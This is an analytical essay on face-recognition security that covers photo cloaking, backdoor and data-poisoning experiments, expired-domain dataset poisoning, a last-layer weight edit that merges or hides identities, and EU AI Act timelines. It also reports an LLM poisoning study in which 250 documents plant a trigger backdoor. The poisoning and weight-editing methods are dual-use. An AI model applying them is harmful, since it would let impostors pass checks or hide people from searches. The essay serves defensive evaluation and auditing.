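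A protection rate of 95% sounds much like an attack success rate of 95%, but the photograph has to defeat every model that anyone later applies to it. If it had a 95% chance against each new model and the chances were independent, it would survive ten models with a probability of

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

For someone planting a backdoor, repetition helps. Only 39% of Unnervik's CASIA-WebFace networks had a usable one-to-one backdoor. An attacker who controlled the training and could make five independent attempts would have at least one usable network with a probability of

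$$1-0.61^{5}\approx 0.92$$

Real models resemble one another, so neither figure is exact. But the backdoor's maker needs only one successful training run, whereas the user has already released her photographs, and a company can reuse them for as long as they resemble her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures of people at 20 were enough to recognise them at 30.

Another problem is that most adults had unaltered photographs online before these tools existed, so a company could train only on those and ignore everything posted since. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legal limits on face recognition, which better ways of altering photographs cannot replace. That follows for anyone whose photographs have long been public. It is less certain for someone who has few photographs online and whom no one is determined to track, though even that person cannot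 know which models will come later.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, every face was already cropped and aligned, which favoured the users. In *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), Oh, Park and Lee tested what happens when the tracker must crop the face from a larger picture. They pasted CASIA-WebFace faces onto background scenes, altered the pictures, then cropped each face and resized it to 112 by 112 pixels. They trained a network from scratch on these crops to tell 25 people apart, a task in which guessing would give 4% accuracy. A separate test used full-size faces of 50 people.

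| Protection | Accuracy without cropping or resizing | After cropping and resizing | With JPEG compression before cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| Unlearnable examples, noise over the whole picture | 7.4% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Unlearnable examples, noise on the face only | not applicable | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| LPID, the new method | 1.6% | 6.8% | 20.8% |

Cropping removes all the noise outside the face, and resizing smooths out the fine detail in the noise that remains. These two routine steps removed almost all the protection of the 2021 method. LPID adds the cropping and resizing, *T*, to the earlier objective, so the loss becomes 𝓛(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*T*(*x* + δ)), *y*) and the noise has to work after both steps. About 93% of the energy of LPID's noise lies in coarse patterns that survive resizing, compared with 33% for noise made without *T*.

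Compression remains a weakness. Saving the pictures at JPEG quality 85 tripled the tracker's accuracy against LPID. Oh and colleagues give the usual range for uploads as about 70 to 85, so many sites would compress the pictures more heavily than the test did.

The tracker in this experiment also had no pretrained extractor. With only 25 people to learn from, it recognised fewer than three-quarters of new photographs even without any protection. A company would normally start with an extractor trained on many thousands of other people. The earlier verification test by Huang and colleagues suggests that such an extractor would perform much better, so the 6.8% is not evidence that LPID would protect anyone from a current commercial system.

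Purification is a more deliberate way to remove protective noise. The company passes the photograph through an image-generating model that filters the noise out. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes pretrained diffusion models, a common type of image generator, as effective tools for this, and criticises an earlier protection method for not accounting for them.

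Two recent tests found that purification weakened protection without removing it, though neither involved photographs in a recogniser's training set. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) tests noise meant to stop image generators from copying a person's face. The noise lowered the similarity score of the generated faces from 0.498 to 0.220, and purification raised it to 0.375, restoring just over half of the lost likeness. *AEGIS* (2025) protects three-dimensional avatars. A recogniser set to an FMR of 0.1% matched one version of the altered avatars to the right person in 4.8% of cases on average across 49 kinds of image processing, and in 15.0% after the full purification sequence. Both tests used general-purpose processing, and a company that trained its extractor on the altered pictures might overcome more of the protection.

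*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) tests its method, FaceCloak, against six recognition models. FaceCloak had an average protection rate of about 87% in a test of its components, and its resistance to compression, blur and added noise varied with the model and the type of processing. A company can choose the model that recognises the altered photographs best, so the lowest of the six rates would be more useful to a user than the average.

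## Comparing poison ratios and success rates across the experiments

Poison ratios in the backdoor experiments range from 0.01% to 80%, and attack success rates (ASRs) range from almost zero to 100%. These percentages are based on different totals, tests and attacker capabilities, so ranking them directly would be misleading. In the table, "about" marks a count calculated from the ratio and the training set size.

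| Attack | Training set; people in the test | What the attacker controls | Poison | What counts as success | ASR | Baseline | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, medium glasses added by software | YouTube frames; same people | Added photographs and their labels | 57 images, about 0.01% of all | The network names the target with a probability above 0.85 | About 90% | 0% with different glasses | 97.5–98.0%; clean network 97.8% |
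| Zelenkova and colleagues, hidden patch | LFW; same people | Photographs, with knowledge of the network's features | About 35–189 images, 15–80% of Powell's | The network takes Powell for Bush | 83–100% | 31% without the patch | 85–93% |
| Sun and colleagues, make-up | PubFig; same people | Photographs and labels, replaceable during training | About 450 images, 10% of all | The network names the target | 92–98% | 1.6% by guessing | Within 0.5 points of a clean network |
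| Unnervik and colleagues, large checkerboard | CASIA-WebFace; same people | Added photographs, labels and their weight in the loss | About 33 images, 0.01% of all | The network takes the impostor for the victim | 98.7% on average | 0.01% by guessing | 84.4%; clean network about 86% |
| Guo and colleagues, attacker's own face | VGGFace2; strangers from LFW | The whole training process | About 201,000 pairs, 1% of all, from ten photographs | The network accepts the attacker as an enrolled person | 56–79% | 0.6–1.8% | 93.5–94.3%; clean network 94.5% |
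| Le Roux and colleagues, patch with false labels | MS1MV2; LFW | Some photographs and labels | About 2,900–290,000 images, 0.05–5% of all | Two different people wearing the patch match | 99–100% | 2.9% in a separate test | Similar to a clean network |
| Le Roux and colleagues, patch with correct labels | MS1MV2; CelebA-Spoof, a set of live and fake faces | Some photographs | 30%, probably of one person's images, or about 20 | Two different people wearing the patch match | 4.1% | 2.9% in a separate test | Similar to a clean network |

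### Equal percentages, different amounts of poison

One per cent of CASIA-WebFace is 4,944 photographs, but one per cent of an average person's images in it is only half a photograph. The 1% of pairs in the Master Key experiment has no exact equivalent in images. The 30% in the last row is also hard to convert, because the estimate of 20 images is based on the MS1MV2 average of 68 per person, and some people have many more.

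Even experiments that count the same thing can differ. In each of these four, the altered photographs made up about 0.01% of all training images:

| Experiment | Altered images | Their share of the images under the affected name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, medium glasses | 57 | About 11% | ASR of about 90% |
| Unnervik and colleagues, large checkerboard | About 33 | About 50% | ASR of 98.7% on average |
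| Shan and colleagues, cloaked photographs | About 45 | 100% | The network misidentified every new photograph |
| Le Roux and colleagues, patch with false labels | About 580 | About 90% | ASR of 0.4% on LFW |

Of the four attacks, only the one with the most altered images failed. It was also the only one in which the network compared faces by their embeddings instead of choosing a name it had learned in training. This fits the earlier evidence that closed-set classifiers are easier to backdoor, but the triggers, networks and training schedules also differed. A poison ratio of 0.01% is therefore not enough on its own to judge whether an attack will succeed.

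### Whether the number or the share matters

The failed attack comes from a series of tests in which Le Roux and colleagues reduced the amount of poison step by step, using MobileFaceNet, one of their five extractor designs. To make their backdoored extractors, they trained a clean network further on the poisoned data for 70 passes, in batches of 1,024 images. The image counts and averages per batch below are calculated from those figures.

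| Poison ratio, share of all images | Approximate number of images | Average per batch | ASR on LFW | ASR on six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290,000 | 51 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 58,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 29,000 | 5 | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | 5,800 | 1 | 99.1% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | 2,900 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 580 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.5–4.2% |

The usual ratio of 5% was thus 100 times what the attack needed. The ASR drops sharply between the last two rows, but the poison's share of the images under the target's name only falls from about 98% to 90%, which is too little to explain the drop.

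Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the network forgets the trigger when too many batches in a row contain no poison. At a poison ratio of 0.05%, about 40% of batches contain at least one poisoned image, compared with 10% at 0.01%. Repeating the last test with batches ten times as large would test this explanation.

The series does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from that of their share of the training set, because the set was always the same size. Dividing the ratio by five also divided the number of poisoned images by five. The earlier classifier attacks have the same limitation. With a faint Hello Kitty overlay (α of 0.05 in training and 0.1 in use), Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 24% with 115 poisoned photographs and 94% with 1,154, but the poisoned share also grew tenfold.

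To separate the two, researchers have to keep the poison fixed and vary the clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a few hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). The backdoor worked if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise.

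The attack succeeded on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Since model size and the amount of text grew together, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the text.

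This is good evidence that a backdoor's success need not depend on the poisoned share of the training data, but the figure of 250 does not carry over to faces, because producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is a different task from moving the embeddings of thousands of faces. The two studies' results on forgetting also differ. The largest language model learned the backdoor even though it trained on about a billion tokens, on average, between poisoned documents, while the face extractor failed to learn its backdoor when about one in every 10,000 images was poisoned.

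The experiments agree more closely that it matters how the poison is spread. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to update its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times, so 50 examples in one batch may be less effective than one example in each of 50 batches.

Planting the same 580 patched photographs in a random tenth of MS1MV2 could settle whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. This would raise the poison ratio to 0.1%, the level at which the attack worked on the full dataset. If the attack still failed, the number of poisoned images would be the likely limit. If it worked, their share would matter, perhaps because it determines how often poisoned images appear in a training batch.

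Which defences make sense depends on whether the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the training data. Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on large datasets with many people and limiting the number of images per person. If the number matters more, a larger dataset gives little protection, but a limit per person could still help. A limit of 100 images would keep the attacker well below the 580 that failed in the open-set test, but it would still allow the 57 that worked against a closed-set classifier.

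### What 3,000 pairs can measure

The standard LFW test has 3,000 pairs of different people, so a single wrong match changes the false match rate (FMR) by 0.033 percentage points. A network that makes no such mistake does not necessarily have an FMR of zero. The highest rate *p* that is still compatible with no errors at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.1\%$$

A network that accepts one stranger in 1,000 would complete the LFW test without a wrong match about one time in 20. LFW therefore cannot show that a network's false match rate is usefully below the 0.1% limit in the Frontex guidelines.

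Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, describe two rules of thumb for how many errors a reliable estimate needs. The stricter rule requires 30 errors. The looser one requires ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about 62% in either direction. With 3,000 pairs, the lowest false match rate (FMR) that LFW can support is 1% under the stricter rule and 0.33% under the looser one. The US standards institute NIST reports its visa and border tests at an FMR of one in a million. Ten errors at that rate would take ten million independent comparisons.

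Pairing each of the 5,749 people in LFW with every other gives 16.5 million pairs, many more than the standard test uses. But pairs that share a person are not independent, since someone with a common type of face may cause many errors. In IJB-C, Dai and colleagues found that 15.6 million comparisons gave only as much information as 2.7 million independent ones at a false match rate of one in a million.

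The Master Key results are an extreme case of this problem. Each success rate is calculated from 5,749 comparisons, all involving the same attacker. The experiment used only three attackers, so it provides little evidence of how much success varies between attackers' faces.

LFW is much better suited to measuring a high attack success rate. If 90% of 3,000 triggered pairs match, the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. Tests on LFW can therefore show that a backdoor works, but not whether the same network rejects impostors at a threshold as strict as a border gate's.

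LFW accuracy also can't distinguish good networks from one another. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained the same network design on MS1MV2 with six different losses, including ArcFace and MagFace. The six networks scored between 99.75% and 99.83% on LFW, a difference of five pairs in 6,000. About half of the remaining errors come from mislabelled pairs, which even a perfect network would be marked wrong on.

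Such small differences can hide serious damage from poison. If poison tripled a network's FMR from 0.1% to 0.3%, three times as many impostors would get through, but the network would make only about six more errors on LFW, and its accuracy would drop by 0.1 points. In 2014, Yi and colleagues suggested a harder set of LFW comparisons, called BLUFR, for anyone who considered the standard test saturated.

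### People who appear in both training and testing

To keep LFW an open-set test, Yi and colleagues removed from CASIA-WebFace anyone whose name also appears in LFW. Comparing names misses people listed differently in the two datasets and faces filed under the wrong person, so it is uncertain how many people from LFW remain in CASIA-WebFace.

Comparing faces instead of names does not remove every overlap either. WebFace260M was filtered by face similarity to exclude people who appear in common test sets, including IJB-C. Dai and colleagues searched the cleaned part of that dataset again and flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C as still present. They checked 100 of these cases by hand and confirmed 69, which suggests a true overlap of about 10%.

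MS1MV2 overlaps with LFW much more. Wu and colleagues found 2,009 people from the LFW test in it, or 47% of those they checked. This affects the open-set results of Le Roux and colleagues, who trained on MS1MV2 and tested on LFW, because many of the "strangers" in their test were in the training data. The overlap would have made a success rate of 70% much harder to interpret, but at poison ratios of 0.5% and above every triggered LFW pair matched, including the pairs of real strangers, so their main finding still holds.

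To measure how overlap between the training data and LFW affects accuracy, Wu and colleagues trained one set of networks after removing the people who also appear in LFW, and another after removing an equal number of other people. Accuracy on LFW differed by at most 0.07 percentage points, or four image pairs. The overlap may be harmless, or LFW may be too easy to reveal the harm.

Dai and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. They tested a network on MS1MV3, another version of the MS1M collection, and flagged 89% of the people in it as also present in the training data. Removing these people from the test raised the false non-match rate (FNMR) by a factor of 3.6 at an FMR of one in 10,000 and by a factor of 13.9 at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random did not have this effect.

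This happens because training separates the embeddings of different people in the training set. When the same people appear in the test, few of them look alike to the model, so the tester can reach the desired FMR with a lower threshold. That threshold accepts too many false matches among new people. It would also accept more triggered faces, so overlap can make a backdoor look more successful than it would be at a correctly set threshold. The overlap in this test was extreme, and the error for CASIA-WebFace and LFW is probably much smaller.

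### What a paper should report

The tester should set the threshold on unaltered photographs of people who are not in the training set, state the resulting false match rate (FMR), and keep the same threshold for the triggered photographs. The paper should also give the number of poisoned images and their share of both the whole training set and the target's images, so readers can convert the ratio themselves.

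The most important addition is a baseline from a clean network given the same triggered photographs. Le Roux and colleagues did not set out to measure this baseline for their backdoored extractors, but other tests in their paper approximate it. In the tests where they backdoored only the anti-spoofing network, they recorded how often the clean extractor matched photographs of two different people carrying the same trigger. They also tested a clean extractor with a mask-like FIBA pattern. All the figures below come from MobileFaceNet in the same pipeline.

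| Trigger on both faces | Clean extractor | Extractor poisoned with false labels | Extractor poisoned with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 2.9% | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| Faint wave over the face | 89.6% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Mask pattern | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

The patch with false labels is a real backdoor, since poisoning raised the match rate by about 95 percentage points. Poisoning added only about six points for the wave and less than one for the mask. Even a clean extractor produces similar features for different people when their images carry either of these two triggers. Poisoning with correct labels added at most three points for any trigger, so its apparent success with the wave and the mask may have nothing to do with poisoning.

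The clean and poisoned results are only roughly comparable. For the patch and the wave, the clean extractor was tested on fake faces, such as printed photographs, while the poisoned ones were tested on live faces. The patch also covered slightly less of the face in the clean test. But fake faces with the patch rarely matched, so fake faces alone are unlikely to explain the 89.6% for the wave.

A second control tests a similar trigger that should not activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tried different glasses, and Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger. Without this test, researchers might not notice that a backdoor meant for one pair of glasses responds to every pair, a flaw that ordinary wearers would soon expose.

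One training run is not enough, because results vary by chance. In the series with decreasing amounts of poison, the ASR on LFW was slightly higher at a ratio of 0.05% than at 0.1%, probably because of ordinary variation. Chen and colleagues repeated their one-photograph attack ten times, and Souly and colleagues trained each of their main models three times. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with an attack that works only 37% of the time, and ten in ten with one that works 74% of the time.

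A trigger that works in edited photographs should also be tested in front of a camera. Le Roux and colleagues backdoored an extractor using pictures of a beige sticky note taken from 20 angles. When software added the note to the test faces, the ASR was 100%. They also photographed ten people holding a real note, over two days. About 70% of the attempts got through the whole system when both photographs came from the same day, but only about 20% did when they came from different days, probably because the lighting and other conditions changed. The trigger also failed if a hand covered two or more sides of the note. An accomplice usually enrols well before anyone uses the backdoor, so the 20% is closer to what an attacker could expect at a real gate.

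## Consequences for deployed biometric systems

A backdoor affects a face-recognition gate only if the operator has bought a network that contains it. The network can be poisoned when its developer scrapes photographs, downloads them from old web links, pays outsiders to label them, or starts from weights that someone else trained.

### Photographs that change after collection

Anyone can post a poisoned photograph online, but an attacker cannot be sure that a company will scrape it and add it to a training set under the right name. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how to remove this uncertainty for datasets that consist of web links.

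The publisher of such a dataset lists each link with a name or caption, and users download the images themselves. If a website owner lets a domain registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and put a different picture at the old address. The list stays the same, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new picture with the old name or caption.

Three of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined contain faces labelled by name. They counted a domain as expired if every lookup from two data centres, in May and August 2022, failed to find it. The image counts in the fifth column are calculated from the percentages.

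| Dataset | Year | Images | On expired domains | An attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17%, or 4,400 images | At least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61%, or 610 images | At least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32%, or 190 images | At least 15 |

The attacker cannot edit the names, but can change the picture at a link labelled with an actor's name. Putting a picture of a stranger in purple sunglasses there has the same effect as relabelling the stranger as the actor.

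Chen's attack with glasses needed 57 photographs under one name. All three image counts exceed 57, but the images for sale are spread across many people. 4,400 images divided evenly among the 2,622 people in VGG Face would be fewer than two each. However, a lapsed fan site might hold dozens of pictures of one actor, and an attacker can choose domains by the names attached to their images. Carlini and colleagues did not report how many images per person were for sale, so it is unclear whether an attack on one name is feasible. The open-set attack of Le Roux and colleagues worked with about 2,900 images under one name and failed with 580, so it seems infeasible with images bought this way.

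To measure downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, and those images made up at least half of its requests to their domains. They could not tell from the logs whether a downloader was a student or a supplier of border gates. They returned error messages instead of images, so they poisoned nobody's data.

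The lapsed-domain study did not test CASIA-WebFace, which circulates as image files. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain cannot alter those files, but anyone who repackages and shares a copy can alter the images in it.

FaceScrub and PubFig, unlike VGG Face, come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Comparing a downloaded image's hash with the published one would show whether it had been replaced, but nearly all the download programs that Carlini and colleagues found skip this step.

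Strict hash checks reject many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, some 183 million had changed within nine months of its release, and a hash check would have rejected all of them. A hash check also cannot detect poisoning if the picture was already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hash.

### Wrong names that nobody planted

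An audit of a face dataset will find wrong names, whether or not an attacker put them there. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) sampled 30 people from CASIA-WebFace and judged whether each image of them was correctly named, wrongly named or doubtful. *RepFace* (2024) gives the resulting estimate as 9.3% to 13% wrong labels. The lower figure presumably counts the doubtful images as correct and the higher one as wrong. If so, the range does not include the uncertainty from using 30 people to represent 10,575.

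An estimated 46,000 to 64,000 of the 494,414 images in CASIA-WebFace have the wrong name. Chen's 57 poisoned photographs would make up about one in a thousand of these errors. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an auditor has to look for a pattern, such as many different people wearing the same glasses under one name.

Checking every image by hand is slow but possible. In a test by Wang and colleagues, volunteers saw three confirmed photographs of a person and then had to find that person in other pictures. The researchers had mixed in images of someone else, which made up 20% of the set. Drawing a box around the right face was the most accurate method. Volunteers found over 90% of the genuine faces this way and wrongly accepted 8.7% of the others. Answering yes or no was the fastest method, at over 1,000 images an hour, but the least reliable.

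With boxes, a volunteer checked 180 to 300 faces an hour, so checking CASIA-WebFace would take about 1,650 to 2,750 hours. If the check missed 8.7% of poisoned images, about five of Chen's 57 would remain. That is far fewer than the attack with glasses used, but five copies of one photograph were enough for the narrower attack with a stored file.

Labellers can also be attackers. Wang and colleagues had 50 annotators clean 2 million images in a month for a dataset called IMDb-Face, about 40,000 images each. A dishonest annotator could label everyone wearing a certain kind of glasses with the same name, without editing any pictures, if the collection had enough pictures of people in those glasses. Giving the same images to several annotators would make this much harder. Wang and colleagues collected nine judgements per face in their test of 30 people, but could afford only the box method for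 the full dataset.

### Cleaning tools and poisoned folders

Companies also clean datasets with software, usually to improve accuracy. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, audited MS1MV3, an already cleaned set of 5.2 million images of 93,431 people. Their best setting for finding near-duplicates removed 15.4% of the images. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 97.20% to 97.27%, whereas removing the same number of images at random gave 97.18%. The network also needed about 24% fewer training steps to match the original result, so suppliers have a reason to remove duplicates even if they are not worried about poisoning.

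Removing near-duplicate images could also remove some poison. The software compares images under the same name by a perceptual hash, a code that stays similar when a picture changes only slightly. It would probably group the five near-copies in Chen's one-photograph attack and keep only one, but it would not group photographs of different people wearing the same sunglasses.

A second tool searches for one person filed under two names, and here cleaning could make an attack worse. Unnervik's poisoned datasets have exactly this arrangement, with the impostor's photographs under his own name and copies with a trigger under the victim's. The software compares the average embeddings of the two folders. Suppose the impostor's and victim's embeddings are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If half of the victim's folder shows the impostor, the cosine between the two folder averages is

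$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71$$

The software then requires several images in each folder to match images in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. The poisoned copies would probably pass, since they are the same photographs with a small addition. In one version of the cleaning, Dias and colleagues merge the names of all confirmed groups. Merging the impostor with the victim would teach the network that they are the same person, even without a trigger.

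Dias and colleagues did not test their tools on poisoned data, so this is a prediction from their rules. A person checking each proposed merge would probably notice two different faces.

### A backdoor made by editing the weights

An attacker can also edit the finished network without touching the training data. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, describe an attacker who downloads a public network, alters its last layer and uploads it again as an improved version. An audit of the training photographs would not reveal this backdoor, because the attack does not change them.

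The last layer multiplies its incoming values by a grid of weights *W* to produce the embedding. The attacker chooses a direction *d* of length 1 and replaces *W* with

$$W'=(I-dd^{\top})W$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged, and *dd*<sup>⊤</sup> extracts the part of the embedding along *d*. The new weights therefore produce the original embedding without that part.

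To make Anna and Ben match, the attacker chooses *d* to point along the difference between their average embeddings. In an invented example with three-number embeddings, *d* is (0.71, −0.71, 0).

| Person | Embedding before the edit | Embedding after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Carol | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The cosine between Anna's and Ben's embeddings rises from 0 to 1, while Carol still matches neither. Embeddings of real photographs scatter around each person's average, and the edit widens that scatter. To compensate, Zehavi and colleagues stretch the embeddings along the direction Anna and Ben now share, typically by a factor of about 1.4.

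A similar edit prevents the system from recognizing a chosen person. The attacker removes the direction of that person's average embedding, which leaves only the random differences between photographs. The system then treats two pictures of that person as pictures of different people.

Both edits need some photographs of the people concerned, but no training data, retraining or trigger to wear. The team tested each edit on FaceNet networks, running 100 attacks on randomly chosen people for each row. FGLFW is a harder version of LFW in which the strangers look alike.

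| Training set and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after merging two people | Merged people match | Accuracy after hiding one person | Hidden person's photos fail to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 89.7% | 98.33% | 97.7% |
| CASIA-WebFace, FGLFW | 92.75% | 92.74% | 67.5% | 92.68% | 99.5% |
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.30% | 94.8% | 99.32% | 97.4% |
| VGGFace2, FGLFW | 94.85% | 94.66% | 77.5% | 94.69% | 99.5% |

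The look-alike pairs in FGLFW lead to a stricter threshold, which makes impersonation harder but hiding easier, because a match is more likely to fail. Zehavi and colleagues do not give the success rates for merged pairs at a fixed false match rate (FMR), so it is unclear how many would pass at the 0.1% FMR that Frontex recommends.

Several attackers could edit the same network without knowing about one another. With ten celebrities hidden in one network, every edit still worked in over 96% of comparisons, and accuracy on LFW fell only from 99.35% to 98.87%.

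A short calculation can detect the simplest version of the attack, because removing a direction lowers the rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions it can produce). But the matrix has many more columns than rows, so the attacker can restore full rank by adding a harmless direction from the spare columns. Comparing the file's hash with the original publisher's would reveal any edit, but a buyer who expects an improved version would expect the hashes to differ.

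### Evidence of real attacks

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale training set. They looked for signs of one by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements, and they found none in LAION-400M. Neither is a face dataset, and the search did not cover VGG Face, FaceScrub or PubFig.

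Researchers created all the backdoors in the face-recognition experiments, from Chen's glasses to Zehavi's edited weights, but criminals may have used one without being noticed. If an impostor passes a gate once as his victim, the system logs a normal entry by the victim. Even if an investigator later discovered the fraud, they could easily mistake it for an ordinary false match, unless the operator had kept the photograph and used another network to repeat the comparison.

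Another, less worrying explanation for the lack of known cases is that attackers may have easier options. A criminal who needs to cross one border, for example, could borrow the passport of someone who looks similar instead of corrupting a supplier's network months in advance. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants repeated access or can reach many sites that use the same network.

### Gates, phones, remote checks and police searches

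| System | What the attacker needs besides the backdoor | What success brings | Remaining checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport gate | The victim's passport | Entry under the victim's name | Document checks, anti-spoofing, border staff |
| Phone | The victim's phone | Access to that phone | Depth and infrared images, limited attempts |
| Remote identity check | The victim's identity card or a convincing copy | An account in the victim's name | Document checks, anti-spoofing, injection detection, sometimes a human reviewer |
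| Police search | Nothing further, if the aim is to stay hidden | No match with the attacker's record | An examiner, but only for the matches that the system returns |

Attacks that require the impostor to wear a trigger are impractical at an airport gate, where staff can ask travellers to remove hats and glasses. Having an accomplice enrol with the trigger is also impractical, because the enrolled picture is a passport photograph and the issuing office would probably reject one with a patch or sunglasses. A backdoor that makes the system match two different people is much more practical, because the impostor carries the victim's genuine passport and shows his own bare face.

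Phones are a poor target for this kind of attack because the attacker would have to corrupt the phone maker's face-recognition network and then steal a particular phone.

A remote check gives the attacker the most freedom, because he chooses the camera and lighting, and no guard is present. If he can replace the camera image with a file, he can use triggers that nobody could wear, such as Chen's transparent cartoon or a faint wave pattern over the whole face. The high success rates measured on edited photographs therefore apply more directly to remote checks than to gates.

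Police searches differ because the system compares one face with a large database and an examiner usually reviews a list of candidates. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a search of a million strangers would return about 1,000 false matches, so examiners are used to discarding wrong suggestions. A backdoor that adds one innocent person to the list may do little harm if the examiner is careful. An edit that hides one person is a more serious threat because the examiner never sees the missing match.

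### Two kinds of injection

Security companies often use "injection attack" to mean feeding an app a stored picture or computer-generated video in place of the image from the phone's camera. This attack leaves the network unchanged and affects only one session. An attacker who injects photographs into the training data acts months earlier and changes how every copy of the network behaves.

Stream injection can deliver the stored file that activates Chen's one-photograph backdoor. Detecting the false stream would then stop the attack, even though the backdoor remained in the network. Detection would not stop the Master Key attacker or a person whose identity has been merged with someone else's, because both stand in front of a genuine camera.

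### What accuracy tests and certificates cover

NIST tests the accuracy of face-recognition software by running developers' submissions on photographs the developers have not seen. This protects well against suppliers who exaggerate their software's accuracy, but it measures errors on ordinary faces.

A test that compares 10,000 people with one another covers about 50 million pairs. A network with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million would wrongly match about 50 of them. A backdoor that merged two of those people would raise the total to about 51. In practice, the two people would probably not be in the test at all.

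Other tests deal with deliberate attacks. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. Laboratories make such fakes and count how many the system accepts. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, uses such tests to certify biometric products. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers false images in the camera stream.

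None of these methods includes a search for an unknown trigger in the network. A laboratory could find one by luck, but glasses other than the trigger pair never activated Chen's backdoor, so trying a few ordinary pairs would prove very little. A certificate for presentation or injection attacks therefore helps in judging how an attacker could deliver a trigger, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the network has a backdoor.

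### European law after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, in a copy that predates the 2026 amendments, high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures against attacks on training data and pre-trained components. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their results. A dishonest labeller fits that description better than a supplier who plants the backdoor himself.

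The article sets no maximum attack success rate and does not prescribe a test for backdoors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and migration.

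Many existing systems have more time to comply, or may never have to. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Modulos, a seller of AI governance software. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* states that components of the EU's own large databases, including those for border control, have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

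The Act also treats the four uses differently. Remote biometric identification is high-risk, but Annex III, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Unlocking a phone, comparing a selfie with an identity card, and operating a gate that only compares a traveller with a passport all appear to fall under this exception. The Act's separate entry on border control also makes an exception for verifying travel documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may affect how authorities apply these categories.

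Article 15 therefore applies most clearly to police searches, where a person already reviews the matches. It probably does not cover ordinary remote identity checks, where the attacker has the most freedom. Other security rules may still apply to those checks.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV to create or expand face-recognition databases, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. This could reduce one way poisoned images enter training data, although it is unclear whether a set of photographs used only for training counts as such a database.

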